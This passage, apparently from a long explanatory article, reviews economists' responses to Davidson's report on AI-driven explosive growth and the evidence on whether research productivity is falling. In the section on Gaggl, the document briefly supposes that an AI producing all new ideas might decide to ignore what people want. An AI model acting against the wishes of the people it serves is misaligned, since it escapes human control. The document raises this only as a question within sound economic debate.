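Jones, Gaggl, Korinek and an anonymous fourth reviewer all accepted in principle that AI could speed up growth by replacing human labour. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper on AI and growth, praised Davidson's account of accumulable inputs. He thought AI could change the growth path either by automating everything in production or by doing the work of many more researchers.

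In *Comments from reviewer*, Gaggl wrote that semi-endogenous models explain past growth best, and that adding AI to them should easily produce explosive growth. He imagined AI completely replacing people in finding new ideas, while people still make the physical goods. If AI is intelligent enough to keep finding ideas at a high and constant rate, he argued, growth should exceed 2% a year. He answered the question of whether it would exceed 30% with "why not?"

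The unnamed reviewer thought AI in research was Davidson's best argument. If AI takes over research and the stock of AI grows by 20% a year, whereas the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, productivity should grow about ten times faster, even though ideas get harder to find. The formula for semi-endogenous growth gives the same ratio but a modest growth rate. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, ideas grow by about 6.5% a year when research effort grows by 20%. For ideas to grow by 30% a year, research effort would have to grow by 93%.

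Two reviewers were less impressed by Davidson's point that models of steady growth depend on knife-edge conditions. Korinek replied that any theory with predictive power restricts what can happen, as Newton's physics does very starkly, and that the restriction needs to be plausible and fit the evidence. The unnamed reviewer added that economists no longer build on the models that need an exact parameter value. Semi-endogenous models do not need one, and they predict slower growth if population growth slows. Davidson also expects growth to slow in that case without advanced AI, so this disagreement affects his theoretical case against steady growth more than his forecast.

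### Extrapolating from the past

Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Jones agreed that growth had accelerated a great deal, citing a 1997 argument by the economist Lant Pritchett. People cannot survive below a certain level of consumption, and if incomes had grown as fast before 1870 as they have since, people further back would have been below that level. Earlier growth must therefore have been close to zero. This argument does not rely on the ancient output figures that Garfinkel distrusted.

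But Jones thought the tenfold ratio was misleading, because it depends on the past growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.1%, it has risen thirtyfold, and if it was 0.03%, a hundredfold. If it was often zero, the ratio is infinite, and the same reasoning would allow infinite growth in the future. Under any of these assumptions, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points. So history shows that growth can rise by 3 points, but it has no example of a rise of nearly 30.

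Davidson agreed about the sensitivity and said it made him less inclined to rely on the ratio. He still found the argument somewhat persuasive. He asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3%. One points out that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other answers that history only supports a rise of 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates sustained through several doublings of output, which rules out arbitrarily low starting points.

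The example shows that the cautious rule can fail, though Davidson made this easier to show by placing his economists just before a large rise. An economist who relied on the ratio around 1970, when world output was growing by about 5% a year, would have expected a rise that has not come in the half century since. The choice of rule also strongly affects Davidson's own statistical model, which gave 2093 as the median date for 30% growth. Davidson notes that the model measures changes in growth as ratios, and that measuring them as differences would put explosive growth much later. For example, if growth starts at 3% and rises by 40% each time output doubles, it passes 30% after seven doublings, or about 75 years. If it instead rises by 1.2 percentage points each time, which is the same first step, it takes 23 doublings, or about 150 years.

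The unnamed reviewer objected to extrapolation itself, giving the example of a daughter who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by the age of 18, but she weighed just over 100. The reviewer agreed with Davidson that nobody can dismiss explosive growth just because it has never happened, since an economist in 1750 could have dismissed modern growth in the same way. But this is no argument in favour of it. The reviewer wanted the report to start from growth of 1–4% a year, the rate since about 1850, and then show why that might change. Davidson said he had meant to present two possible defaults, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the acceleration of the past 10,000, and he edited the abstract.

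Korinek made a similar point using the size of living things as an analogy. Organisms stayed single-celled for billions of years and then grew faster and faster until there were dinosaurs. Extending that trend would predict animals tall enough to touch the Moon. Growth models describe patterns that economists do not fully understand, he wrote, so nobody knows how long the patterns will last. Several unrelated processes may have produced the record by chance. He gave some weight to steady growth, some to acceleration and a significant amount to neither. He also thought the industrial revolution was a break in the underlying relationships, and if such breaks happen, the earlier record cannot predict the next one. Davidson agreed, and the final report states that all the growth models may omit important forces.

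### Twenty-five years at 30%

Jones calculated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (about 700 times with exact compounding). American income per person is now about 100 times starvation level, so in 25 years the world would have to make ten times the gains of all human history, which include aeroplanes, open-heart surgery and satellites. He also calculated that a century of such growth would multiply income 250 billion times, which he regarded as practically the same as a singularity.

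Davidson replied that this comparison understates past progress, because for most of history better technology fed more people instead of raising incomes. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring about as much technical progress as the last hundred years. In his blog post, he gives examples of change at ten times the past speed. British and American factories and homes would have switched to electricity in seven years instead of the 70 years from 1880 to 1950. Mobile phones would have gone from the first commercial model to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in four years.

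Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison, and said that the length of the period was what mattered. Sustained growth of 30% still seemed very extreme to him, but a limited period, "like a decade", seemed "more plausible". A decade is almost long enough to meet Davidson's definition, which requires a little more than ten years. Ten years of 30% growth would still raise income about fourteenfold, and Jones never gave a probability for that.

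### New equipment and old interests

Growth this fast would also mean replacing most of the world's equipment. Jones pointed out that the change from horses to aeroplanes replaced most stables with airports, supply chains and pilots. The next change would have to be larger and happen almost instantly. If the successor to the aeroplane were an underground railway that crossed the United States in a minute, somebody would have to build it, and the old aircraft, businesses and skills would become worthless.

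Davidson suggested ways to raise output without much new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. If AI allowed everyone to live like those people, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI systems could also learn from material on the internet to be expert doctors, lawyers, teachers and programmers, and people could run many copies of each one. Similar systems could guide plumbers or factory workers through each job, and might eventually direct robots.

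Jones answered that the first suggestion is outside the scope of models of AI and growth, which describe the richest countries, where technology is most advanced. Most countries are far behind, and economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption, conflict and other failures of government. He saw no explanation of how AI would solve these problems, or why it would narrow the gaps between rich and poor within a country, which are just as persistent. He granted that faster growth would be more achievable if AI did solve the problems of development.

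Davidson replied that education and skill also explain part of the gap between countries, and that AI could supply these directly. Skilled people who move from rich countries to poor ones often earn nearly as much as before, which suggests that poor countries could use many more of them. This is reasonable evidence for a shortage of skill, but it comes from small numbers of migrants, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if an entire workforce became highly skilled while courts and governments stayed the same.

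Jones also expected resistance from people who would lose their jobs or their investments. Pilots and airlines would oppose a replacement for aircraft, doctors and lawyers would oppose AI that does their work, and governments would be unlikely to dismiss large numbers of workers with powerful unions. Most of the world already lives in countries that do not fully use existing technology. Davidson thought regulated professionals might keep signing the papers while AI did the work. Jones answered that any part of the job that still needed people would limit the gains.

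Davidson conceded that politics could delay growth significantly, but he doubted that it could stop it forever. He argued that if a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively until others copied it or it produced most of the world's output. This assumes that the region could get the materials, energy and equipment it needed, some of which other countries might control. It also leaves open how long the delay would last, which matters because Davidson's estimate only runs to 2100.

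### Tasks that stay slow

Most of Jones's scepticism came from bottlenecks, the parts of the economy that do not improve. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But corn has become so cheap that such harvests barely affect total output, and farming's share of American output has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent. The number of calculations that a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed. People spend a growing share of their income on things that improve slowly, such as travel, health care and restaurant meals, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

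Even complete automation might not produce explosive growth. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not make a journey faster, and the extra traffic could slow it down. Travel would only become 1,000 times more productive if somebody invented a vehicle 1,000 times faster. Explosive growth would therefore depend mainly on research, which Jones thought had its own bottlenecks. Any set of facts fits an unlimited number of theories, so scientists need new experiments to choose between them, and experiments take time. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait for someone to build one. In 2021, Jones did not think machine learning was close to taking over general thinking.

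Davidson himself calls an unforeseen bottleneck, such as slow mining or slow experiments, one of the strongest objections to explosive growth. In his exchange with Jones, he argued that top-quality thinking is scarce today, so output could grow a lot before Baumol's effect became important. Jones saw no reason for this delay, because prices would fall as soon as quantities rose.

They then disagreed about the size of the gain. Jones had calculated that if AI did half of all tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds, got a fourfold rise. Jones did not state the elasticity he used, but in Davidson's version of the calculation, an elasticity of a half gives a twofold rise, and a 50% rise requires about 0.37. So the two results may differ only because they use different elasticities,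 which economists find hard to measure. At 30% growth a year, a fourfold rise takes about five years and a 50% rise about a year and a half, so neither gain could provide ten years of explosive growth by itself.

Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were limited to services that need no new infrastructure. But he asked whether the AI systems could turn to something else that people value, such as research on extending life or designing robots for building work. The rest of his case and a good part of his forecast depend on the answer. He writes that he did "very little research" on the 25% chance he gave to an unforeseen bottleneck. If that chance were 90%, as a sceptic like Jones might believe, his 27% forecast would fall to about 4%. A later section covers the formal models of these limits.

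### Working less and wanting other things

The unnamed reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in world output at about zero, even if AI could replace people in every task. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of input, at about 20%. The two estimates differ because of how people would respond to becoming rich.

The first response is to work less. Suppose productivity rises by 30% a year and a third of that reaches wages. Real wages then rise by 10% a year and double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 would earn about four times their starting salary at 35, even without a promotion. If their savings also earned high returns, they could retire. Others might work 15 hours a week, or every second year. People already work much less than their grandparents did, probably because productivity has risen. If people supply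 less labour and capital as productivity rises, output may not grow at all.

A 23% fall in all inputs would cancel a 30% rise in productivity, which is easy to imagine over one year. But cancelling ten years of such growth would require inputs to fall by 93%. Davidson answered instead that people could stop working without any loss of output if AI and robots did the producing. Output would then be proportional to capital, as in Y = AK. The reviewer thought this would probably be right eventually, but that people might even then choose to own less capital instead of more, because one family can use only so many robot servants.

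The second response is that people spend a smaller share of their income on products that become much easier to make. People want some shoes and some concerts, and they do not give up concerts when shoes get cheaper. Growth in total productivity is an average across products, weighted by spending, so it moves towards the growth rate of the product that improves most slowly. Suppose one product improves by 50% a year and another by 10%, that people always buy them in equal amounts, and that each starts with half of all spending. Productivity then grows by 27% in the first year, 15% in the sixth and 11% in the eleventh. If the first product improved faster, the slowdown would come sooner.

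The reviewer named three ways growth could escape this limit. AI might improve every product by at least 20% a year. People might treat products as substitutes and buy more of whatever becomes cheap. AI might also keep inventing new kinds of product. The reviewer considered the first two unlikely, because it is hard to see how AI would improve a massage or a dinner out, and people might not want it to. The reviewer also expected some goods and services to sell because people make them slowly and by hand.

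Davidson objected that most people are far from having enough. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so catching up would multiply output by six, and some people earn 10 to 1,000 times the American average. The reviewer accepted the first point, agreeing that billions of people still need refrigerators and houses and that the effects of demand might not matter for a long time, perhaps 100 years. But the reviewer argued that if output grew by 30% a year, everybody would soon be rich enough for those effects to matter.

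The comparison with the very rich persuaded the reviewer much less. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has about 60,000 times the reviewer's wealth but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He invests most of his income and probably spends the rest on goods that take a lot of work to make, such as a suit made from yarn hand-spun by Peruvian villagers. The reviewer imagined 99 ordinary people who each consume one unit of goods, which takes one unit of input to make, and one Bezos who consumes 10,000 units that each take two. If everyone lived like Bezos, consumption would rise about a hundredfold, but output per unit of input would fall slightly, from just over one half to one half.

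Consumption rises a hundredfold in this example, so the example supports Davidson's claim about output as much as the reviewer's about productivity. It doesn't show where the extra inputs would come from, and Davidson's answer is machines. The reviewer agreed that most people are poor and should be able to consume more, but doubted that the world would want to spend so many inputs on hand-made suits. The reviewer had also allowed earlier that productivity might not level off until it reached 100 or 1,000 times its present level. At 30% a year, output takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of about zero unless people cut their hours very sharply or something else holds growth well below 30%. The reviewer did not give a revised probability.

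Finally, Davidson asked about robots that can mine materials and build more robots without human help, and whether people would stop making them once they had enough butlers or go on making them for health research. The reviewer thought they might go on without limit, because people always want better health and longer lives, and want them more as they become richer. Military competition has the same effect, since each country wants to be stronger than its rivals however cheap weapons become. So the demand objection is weakest for health and defence, and strongest for household goods and personal services.

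### A few decades, then enough

Gaggl also thought that human wants could limit growth, but he put the limit much further away. He took the richest people's consumption as the most that anybody could use. As a rough ceiling for one person's yearly consumption, he used the rise in Bill Gates's net worth between 2017 and 2018, which was about $4 billion. World output per person was about $23,000 in 2017, adjusted for price differences between countries. If output grew 30% a year, the average person would reach $4 billion in about 46 years, or about 56 years if the population grew to 100 billion. At 2% a year, it would take 600 to 800 years.

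Gates's gain in net worth is a poor measure of his consumption, because he did not spend the $4 billion on himself. But the time the average person would take to reach the ceiling depends surprisingly little on its level. A ceiling of $1 million, the figure Davidson used with Jones, is 4,000 times lower, yet reaching it would still take about 14 years. Either ceiling leaves time for more than a decade of explosive growth.

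Gaggl then asked what further research would be for, citing Edmund Phelps's "Golden Rule", which identifies the highest consumption an economy can sustain. Davidson replied that better technology could raise consumption without using more resources. Gaggl agreed that growth might continue for many reasons, but he expected people who had all they wanted to look for something else, such as more variety. Innovation and happiness could then keep rising while measured output per person stopped growing. Because of this limit, he doubted the projections in which growth accelerates for a very long time, though explosive growth for a few decades seemed conceivable to him.

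His calculation also matters for policy. He and Korinek had studied how governments might encourage inventions that help workers instead of replacing them, to avoid inequality and unrest. He wrote that such efforts might not be worthwhile if replacing all workers could make the whole world extremely rich within fifty years, and that governments could redistribute income during the transition instead. This holds only if people stay in control of the machines. Gaggl asked when AI that produces all the ideas would decide to ignore what people want, and whether it would then care about growth at all.

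### Growth that human accounts leave out

Korinek began his review by asking what would grow. He thought AI might take off while measured output stayed fairly flat, and called this one of his central scenarios. Output figures count final goods, which people either consume or invest in equipment for later production. National accounts treat the electricity and maintenance an AI system uses as intermediate goods, which do not count towards output in their own right. If AI systems pushed up the price of energy, real output for humans could even fall.

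He illustrated it with two islands that trade with each other. Humans on one sell oil, and their technology hardly changes. AIs on the other sell services, and their technology doubles every year. The humans are delighted with the services, but these make up only a small part of what they buy, and oil costs them more each year. Human output rises modestly, while output on the AI island almost doubles every year. For example, if AI services made up 5% of human consumption and doubled in a year while nothing else changed, human consumption would rise by 5%.

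Korinek acknowledges a limit to this scenario. Data centres count as investment, so building them adds to measured output. If the AI island grew by adding computers and factories owned by humans, much of that growth would be counted in gross world product. Measured output could stay flat only if the AI economy used its gains mainly for running costs, or if human accounts did not cover what it owned.

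Davidson took up the distinction in his reply to Jones, writing that output for AIs, including what AIs and robots consume, could plausibly grow by 30% a year for longer than output for humans. That weakens the objection that people will run out of things to want, but only if output includes goods that no human wants. It also means that someone who doesn't expect explosive growth in gross world product may still expect AI to change the world radically.

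Korinek also saw no clear sign in the data that machines had been getting steadily better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, as he would expect if labour is to become something people can accumulate. He still thought people should take accelerating growth seriously over periods that matter to them, though not for ever, and suggested that an energy shortage might limit advanced AI in the short term.

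### Where the reviewers stood

The table shows the four reviewers' positions on Davidson's mechanism, the conditions it needs to work, the 30% growth threshold, and the probability of explosive growth.

| Reviewer | Mechanism | Conditions | 30% threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Accepted in theory | AI must do every task, and more machines must mean more output, or AI must greatly speed up research; he doubted both | Far outside any precedent if sustained; a decade is "more plausible" | "Very unlikely", no figure |
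| Unnamed reviewer | Accepted, mainly for AI in research | Fast progress in nearly all products, and people who go on working, saving and wanting more | Should separate output from productivity and start from growth of 1–4% | About 0% for output, about 20% for productivity |
| Korinek | Accepted, as increasing returns to accumulable inputs | A break in past relationships, of which he saw no clear sign | Leaves out an AI takeoff in which human output stagnates | No figure; some weight on steady growth, some on acceleration, some on neither |
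| Gaggl | Accepted, and easy to model | AI that keeps finding ideas; people who stay in charge and still want more | Possible for a few decades | Above zero, no figure |

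## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Two of Davidson's reviewers, Gaggl and the unnamed one, expected AI to speed up growth by doing research, even though each discovery takes more effort than the last. The best-known estimates of how much more effort each one takes come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Jones had rejected φ = 1 in 1995.

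### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They measure effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. If a company spends $200 million on research in a year when such a worker earns $100,000, it counts as having 2,000 "effective researchers", even if half the money bought laboratory equipment. They divide by wages rather than prices because wages rise faster in a growing economy, so a research team of constant size costs more every year even after inflation. Counting that extra cost as extra research would make research productivity seem to fall even if nothing about research had changed.

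If φ is below 1, research productivity falls as technology improves. Bloom and colleagues use β for the percentage by which it falls for each 1% improvement in technology. If λ is 1, β equals 1 − φ.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treat this as steady growth of 35% a year. Keeping it up in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell about 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. Diminishing returns are weak here, since each 1% improvement in chips made the next 1% take only slightly more research. Research productivity still fell quickly because chips improved so quickly.

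Crops are easier to compare over time than most products. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, points out that an ear of corn, unlike a phone, is much the same as it was fifty years ago. Yields of the major crops have risen steadily for half a century while research on them has grown. Bloom and colleagues' narrow count of the researchers includes only those breeding better seeds, and their broader count adds those working to protect crops from weeds and pests.

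For medicine, they measured the years of life saved as fewer people died of a disease, and divided them by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on it. Research productivity fell for cancer and heart disease, by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 depending on the disease and the measure of research. For publicly traded firms, they compared growth in each firm's sales, employment or market value with its research.

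| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 | −6.2 to −3.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 | −5.3 to −2.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 | −5.8 to −2.7 |
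| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| Public firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Research productivity rose for cotton on the broader count but fell elsewhere. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) found similar declines in three decades of data on firms in China and Germany.

Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the country has to double its research every 13 years just to keep growth constant. The fall in productivity is the 23-fold rise in research effort multiplied by a 1.8-fold slowdown in growth, so the result depends mostly on whether they measured research effort correctly.

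The values of φ in the table are less certain than those of β. When growth stays steady while research effort rises steadily, the data determine only the ratio λ / (1 − φ), the returns to research. For the whole economy, a λ of 0.5 with a φ of about −0.5 fits as well as a λ of 1 with a φ of −2.1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods by researchers who also tried them on chess programs and other software, concludes that better statistics alone cannot overcome the problems of measurement and model choice.

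### What counts as one idea?

The strongest criticism concerns the definition of an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate that chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over the same period. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. If each idea instead raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold.

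Bloom and colleagues define ideas as percentage improvements, which they call "clearly just a convenient definition". They grant that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. That is the relevant question for growth theory. In Romer's model, 18 times as many researchers should produce growth 18 times as fast. Chips improved at the same percentage rate throughout, so the prediction fails however ideas are defined. But the result does not show that engineers have good ideas less often than they used to, which is how many readers understood the paper's actual title.

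In medicine the objection is more damaging, because Bloom and colleagues changed their definition. Life expectancy has tended to rise linearly, so they counted years of life gained instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues calculate that percentages would give a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity for one group of medical researchers. They argue that each additional year of life probably takes more ideas than the last, and a measure built on that assumption gives a 1.2-fold rise in research productivity between 1975 and 2006. The medical figures therefore cannot be compared with those for chips, and they provide little evidence about φ.

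Crop yields have also risen by roughly constant amounts, but Bloom and colleagues measured their growth in percentages. If a field yields 80 bushels and gains 2 a year, its growth rate is 2.5% in the first year and half that by the time it yields 160. A constant number of researchers would then seem half as productive, although they add as many bushels as before. This accounts for only part of the decline, since research productivity in corn fell about fiftyfold on the narrow count.

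Guzey and colleagues also doubt that case studies can show whether ideas are getting harder to find overall. An economist two centuries ago could have studied mechanical gears and found that each improvement took more effort than the last, without learning anything about transistors. Nicholas Bloom has agreed in an interview that progress in any single area is bound to slow, and that what matters is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

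The figures for the whole economy are meant to settle that, since total growth includes the contribution of new fields. But they measure ideas by TFP, which a new regulation or weaker competition can lower without changing the supply of ideas. Guzey and colleagues reject TFP altogether as a measure of innovation. The case studies and the totals still support each other to some extent. The studies of chips and crops are evidence against Young's model of multiplying products, and total growth is evidence against the idea that new products have made up the difference.

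### What research spending buys

The American total for research spending covers what national accounts call intellectual property products, which include software and original films and books as well as research and development. Spending on films is not a search for better technology, so the rise in research effort may look larger than it was. Tax credits for research also give firms a reason to label more of their work as research.

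Researchers' average ability may also have fallen. As a growing share of workers moves into research, the later arrivals may be less suited to it. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modelled this and found that it lowers measured research productivity only temporarily, since the decline stops once the share of workers in research stops rising. That would make φ less negative than Bloom and colleagues estimate. But even if average ability had halved, that would explain only a factor of 2 in the 41-fold fall in research productivity.

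### The burden of knowledge

φ might be negative because ideas run out, like the fish in Charles Jones's pond. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, has proposed another reason, the "burden of knowledge". In a 2009 paper he argued that people have to learn what earlier researchers discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must study for longer, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Either way, each discovery takes more researcher time, even if the supply of possible discoveries is endless.

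His evidence is that inventors now obtain their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. In separate work on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, he found that the average age at which they did their greatest work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. A later start leaves people fewer working years, which reduces what each can contribute.

These trends fit his theory, but they could also have other causes. Universities may require longer training than research needs, and teams may grow because equipment is expensive. The distinction between the two mechanisms matters for policy because better teaching, or tools that make existing knowledge easier to use, would lighten the burden of knowledge but would not replace the easy ideas that have already been found.

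### Gordon and Cowen on the American slowdown

The economist Robert Gordon measures growth itself rather than growth per researcher. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that American TFP grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 and only about a third as fast afterwards, except during a faster decade that began in 1994. Gordon attributes the earlier growth to inventions that could happen only once, including electric power, the combustion engine and running water. Computers and the internet, he argues, changed a narrower part of life, mainly communication and entertainment. He adds that rising education contributes less to growth than it once did and that the population is ageing.

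Tyler Cowen, another American economist, made a related argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He wrote that the United States had long enjoyed "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, bright children with little schooling, and major technologies that firms could still exploit, but had used up most of it by the 1970s. Cowen still expects a recovery, and his subtitle says America will eventually feel better. *Draft for comment*, an online essay about the Bloom paper, contrasts this with Gordon's talk of "the death of innovation".

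Gordon's choice of period affects how alarming his figures look. He estimates that TFP grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1890 and 1920, so the faster growth of the mid-twentieth century may have been the exception. Slower growth is also a separate finding from falling research productivity. The Bloom paper would report a large decline in research productivity even if growth had never slowed, because research effort rose so much. The online essay adds that growth need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find, as the semi-endogenous models also imply.

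### Papers and patents that change less

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in citations. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, they analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They used a score that distinguishes work that makes earlier research obsolete from work that builds on it. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* gives the formula:

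D = (n_i − n_j) ÷ (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 6 later papers cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. The score is close to 1 when nearly all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references.

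Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruption score had fallen in every broad field since the Second World War. For papers, it fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed about the same, but the average fell because researchers published much more work of other kinds. That resembles the pattern in chips, where many more researchers produced a constant rate of progress. *In search of innovative potential*, an article on measuring disruption, describes the wide debate that followed over whether science was stagnating. It lists the exhaustion of easy discoveries and longer training among the suggested causes.

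The most serious criticism concerns papers with no recorded references. If a database lists no references for a paper, n_j and n_k are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports a check of 100 randomly chosen patents and papers of this kind. In the original documents, 98% of the patents and 93% of the papers did have references. Such errors are more common in old records, which makes old work look more disruptive than it was. Without these entries, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

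A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), defends the original finding with a regression that accounts for missing references. Papers without recorded references score 0.69 higher than others in this regression, and patents without them score 0.54 higher, so the error has a large effect on scores. Papers from 1969 still score 0.013 lower than papers from the start of the series. The difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1.

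Disruption scores also depend on citation habits. When papers list more references, more later papers cite at least one of them, so n_k rises and the score moves towards zero even if the science is just as original. Disruption scores are therefore much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the record of growth and research spending. They also measure how researchers use each other's work, which may have little to do with how much that work adds to output.

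### More patents, less growth

The strongest recent challenge comes from Fort and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They find the same basic puzzle in their own data on American businesses, where research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. Bloom and colleagues infer from this that ideas are harder to find. Fort and colleagues think that doesn't follow, because research produces ideas and ideas then produce growth, so either link could have weakened.

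They used confidential Census Bureau records to match American firms to their patents, and tested each link separately.

- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded firms, the group that many earlier researchers had studied, but even those firms produced more heavily cited and breakthrough patents per dollar.
- A firm that raised its research spending by 1% obtained about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Doubling research spending thus went from yielding about 20% more patents to yielding about 39% more.
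- After allowing for research spending, they found a clear decline in the average firm's patents in only 2 of 18 versions of the calculation.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent years.

The decline was in the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas. Changes in regulation or competition could also be responsible. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, among others, had already argued that knowledge was passing less readily from leading firms to the rest, which would also help explain why fewer new firms challenge the old ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* sums up such explanations for general readers by suggesting that ideas have become harder to sell.

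Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Firms keep some ideas secret and cannot patent others, and those may be the ideas that are running out. Patent offices have also changed what they accept. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, but it did not.

Their results are also easier to reconcile with semi-endogenous growth than their title suggests. Suppose that each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock of ideas and that λ is 1. Patents per researcher then equal δ × A^φ, which rises over time if φ is above 0. Growth per researcher, the measure Bloom and colleagues use, equals δ × A^(φ − 1), which falls if φ is below 1. Any φ between 0 and 1 therefore produces both findings. Under these assumptions, the patent data contradict the estimate of −2 for the whole economy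 but not the claim that steady growth needs ever more researchers. The data would support φ = 1 only if each patent raised productivity by a fixed percentage, but in that case something else must have held growth down while research tripled.

Economists on both sides accept that research effort has risen several-fold without raising growth. They disagree about whether the cause lies in finding ideas or in what happens to ideas afterwards. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, applies this point to AI. A large supply of artificial researchers is exactly what growth needs if Bloom and colleagues are right, but it would not remove the obstacle if good ideas no longer spread or no longer change how firms work.

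## Does falling research productivity rule out an acceleration?

People who expect growth to fade cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. People who think AI could make growth explode accept the finding but argue that AI could supply the extra research. With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort has to grow three times as fast as technology. The two sides disagree about whether anything can make research effort grow that fast.

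### When only people do research

As long as only people can do research, research effort eventually rises or falls with the population. Charles Jones asked in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) what growth models predict if the population shrinks. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay constant. In the United Nations figures Jones used, women had an average of 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

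If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, their total future research equals only what today's number would do in 100 years. Because ideas get harder to find, this limited amount of research produces only a limited improvement in technology. Jones starts from growth of 1% a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, growth falls to just under 0.3% a year after 50 years and to about 0.13% after 100, and income per person levels off about 60% above its present level. With β at 2 and λ at 0.75, which fit the American data about as well, income levels off about 90% above its present level.

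Even in Romer's model, where φ is 1, income levels off at 170% above its present level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a 2019 book on falling birth rates, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. With a constant population, by contrast, income would reach the 60% mark after 100 years and then keep growing without limit, though ever more slowly.

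Jones disputes other economists' suggestion that a shrinking population could keep getting richer because fewer people would share the same machines. He argues that machines wear out at 3–5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year or less, so the stock of machines would shrink along with the number of workers. He also considers policies that raise the birth rate. If a government adopts the best policy early enough, growth continues for ever, but if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to stagnation.

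Jones writes that his results are not a forecast, and he names AI as one of the things that could prove them wrong. The model shows what happens if the population keeps shrinking and nothing replaces the missing researchers. Low birth rates today are good evidence that population growth will slow, but much weaker evidence that the population will shrink for a century or more.

### When output pays for research

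Now suppose that machines, including AI, can do every job, and that research is one of those jobs. In the earlier example of full automation, output was Y = A × K, and capital grew at the rate s × A before wear and tear. If people also spend a fixed share of output on AI researchers, research effort is proportional to A × K. With λ at 1, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A × K ÷ A^β

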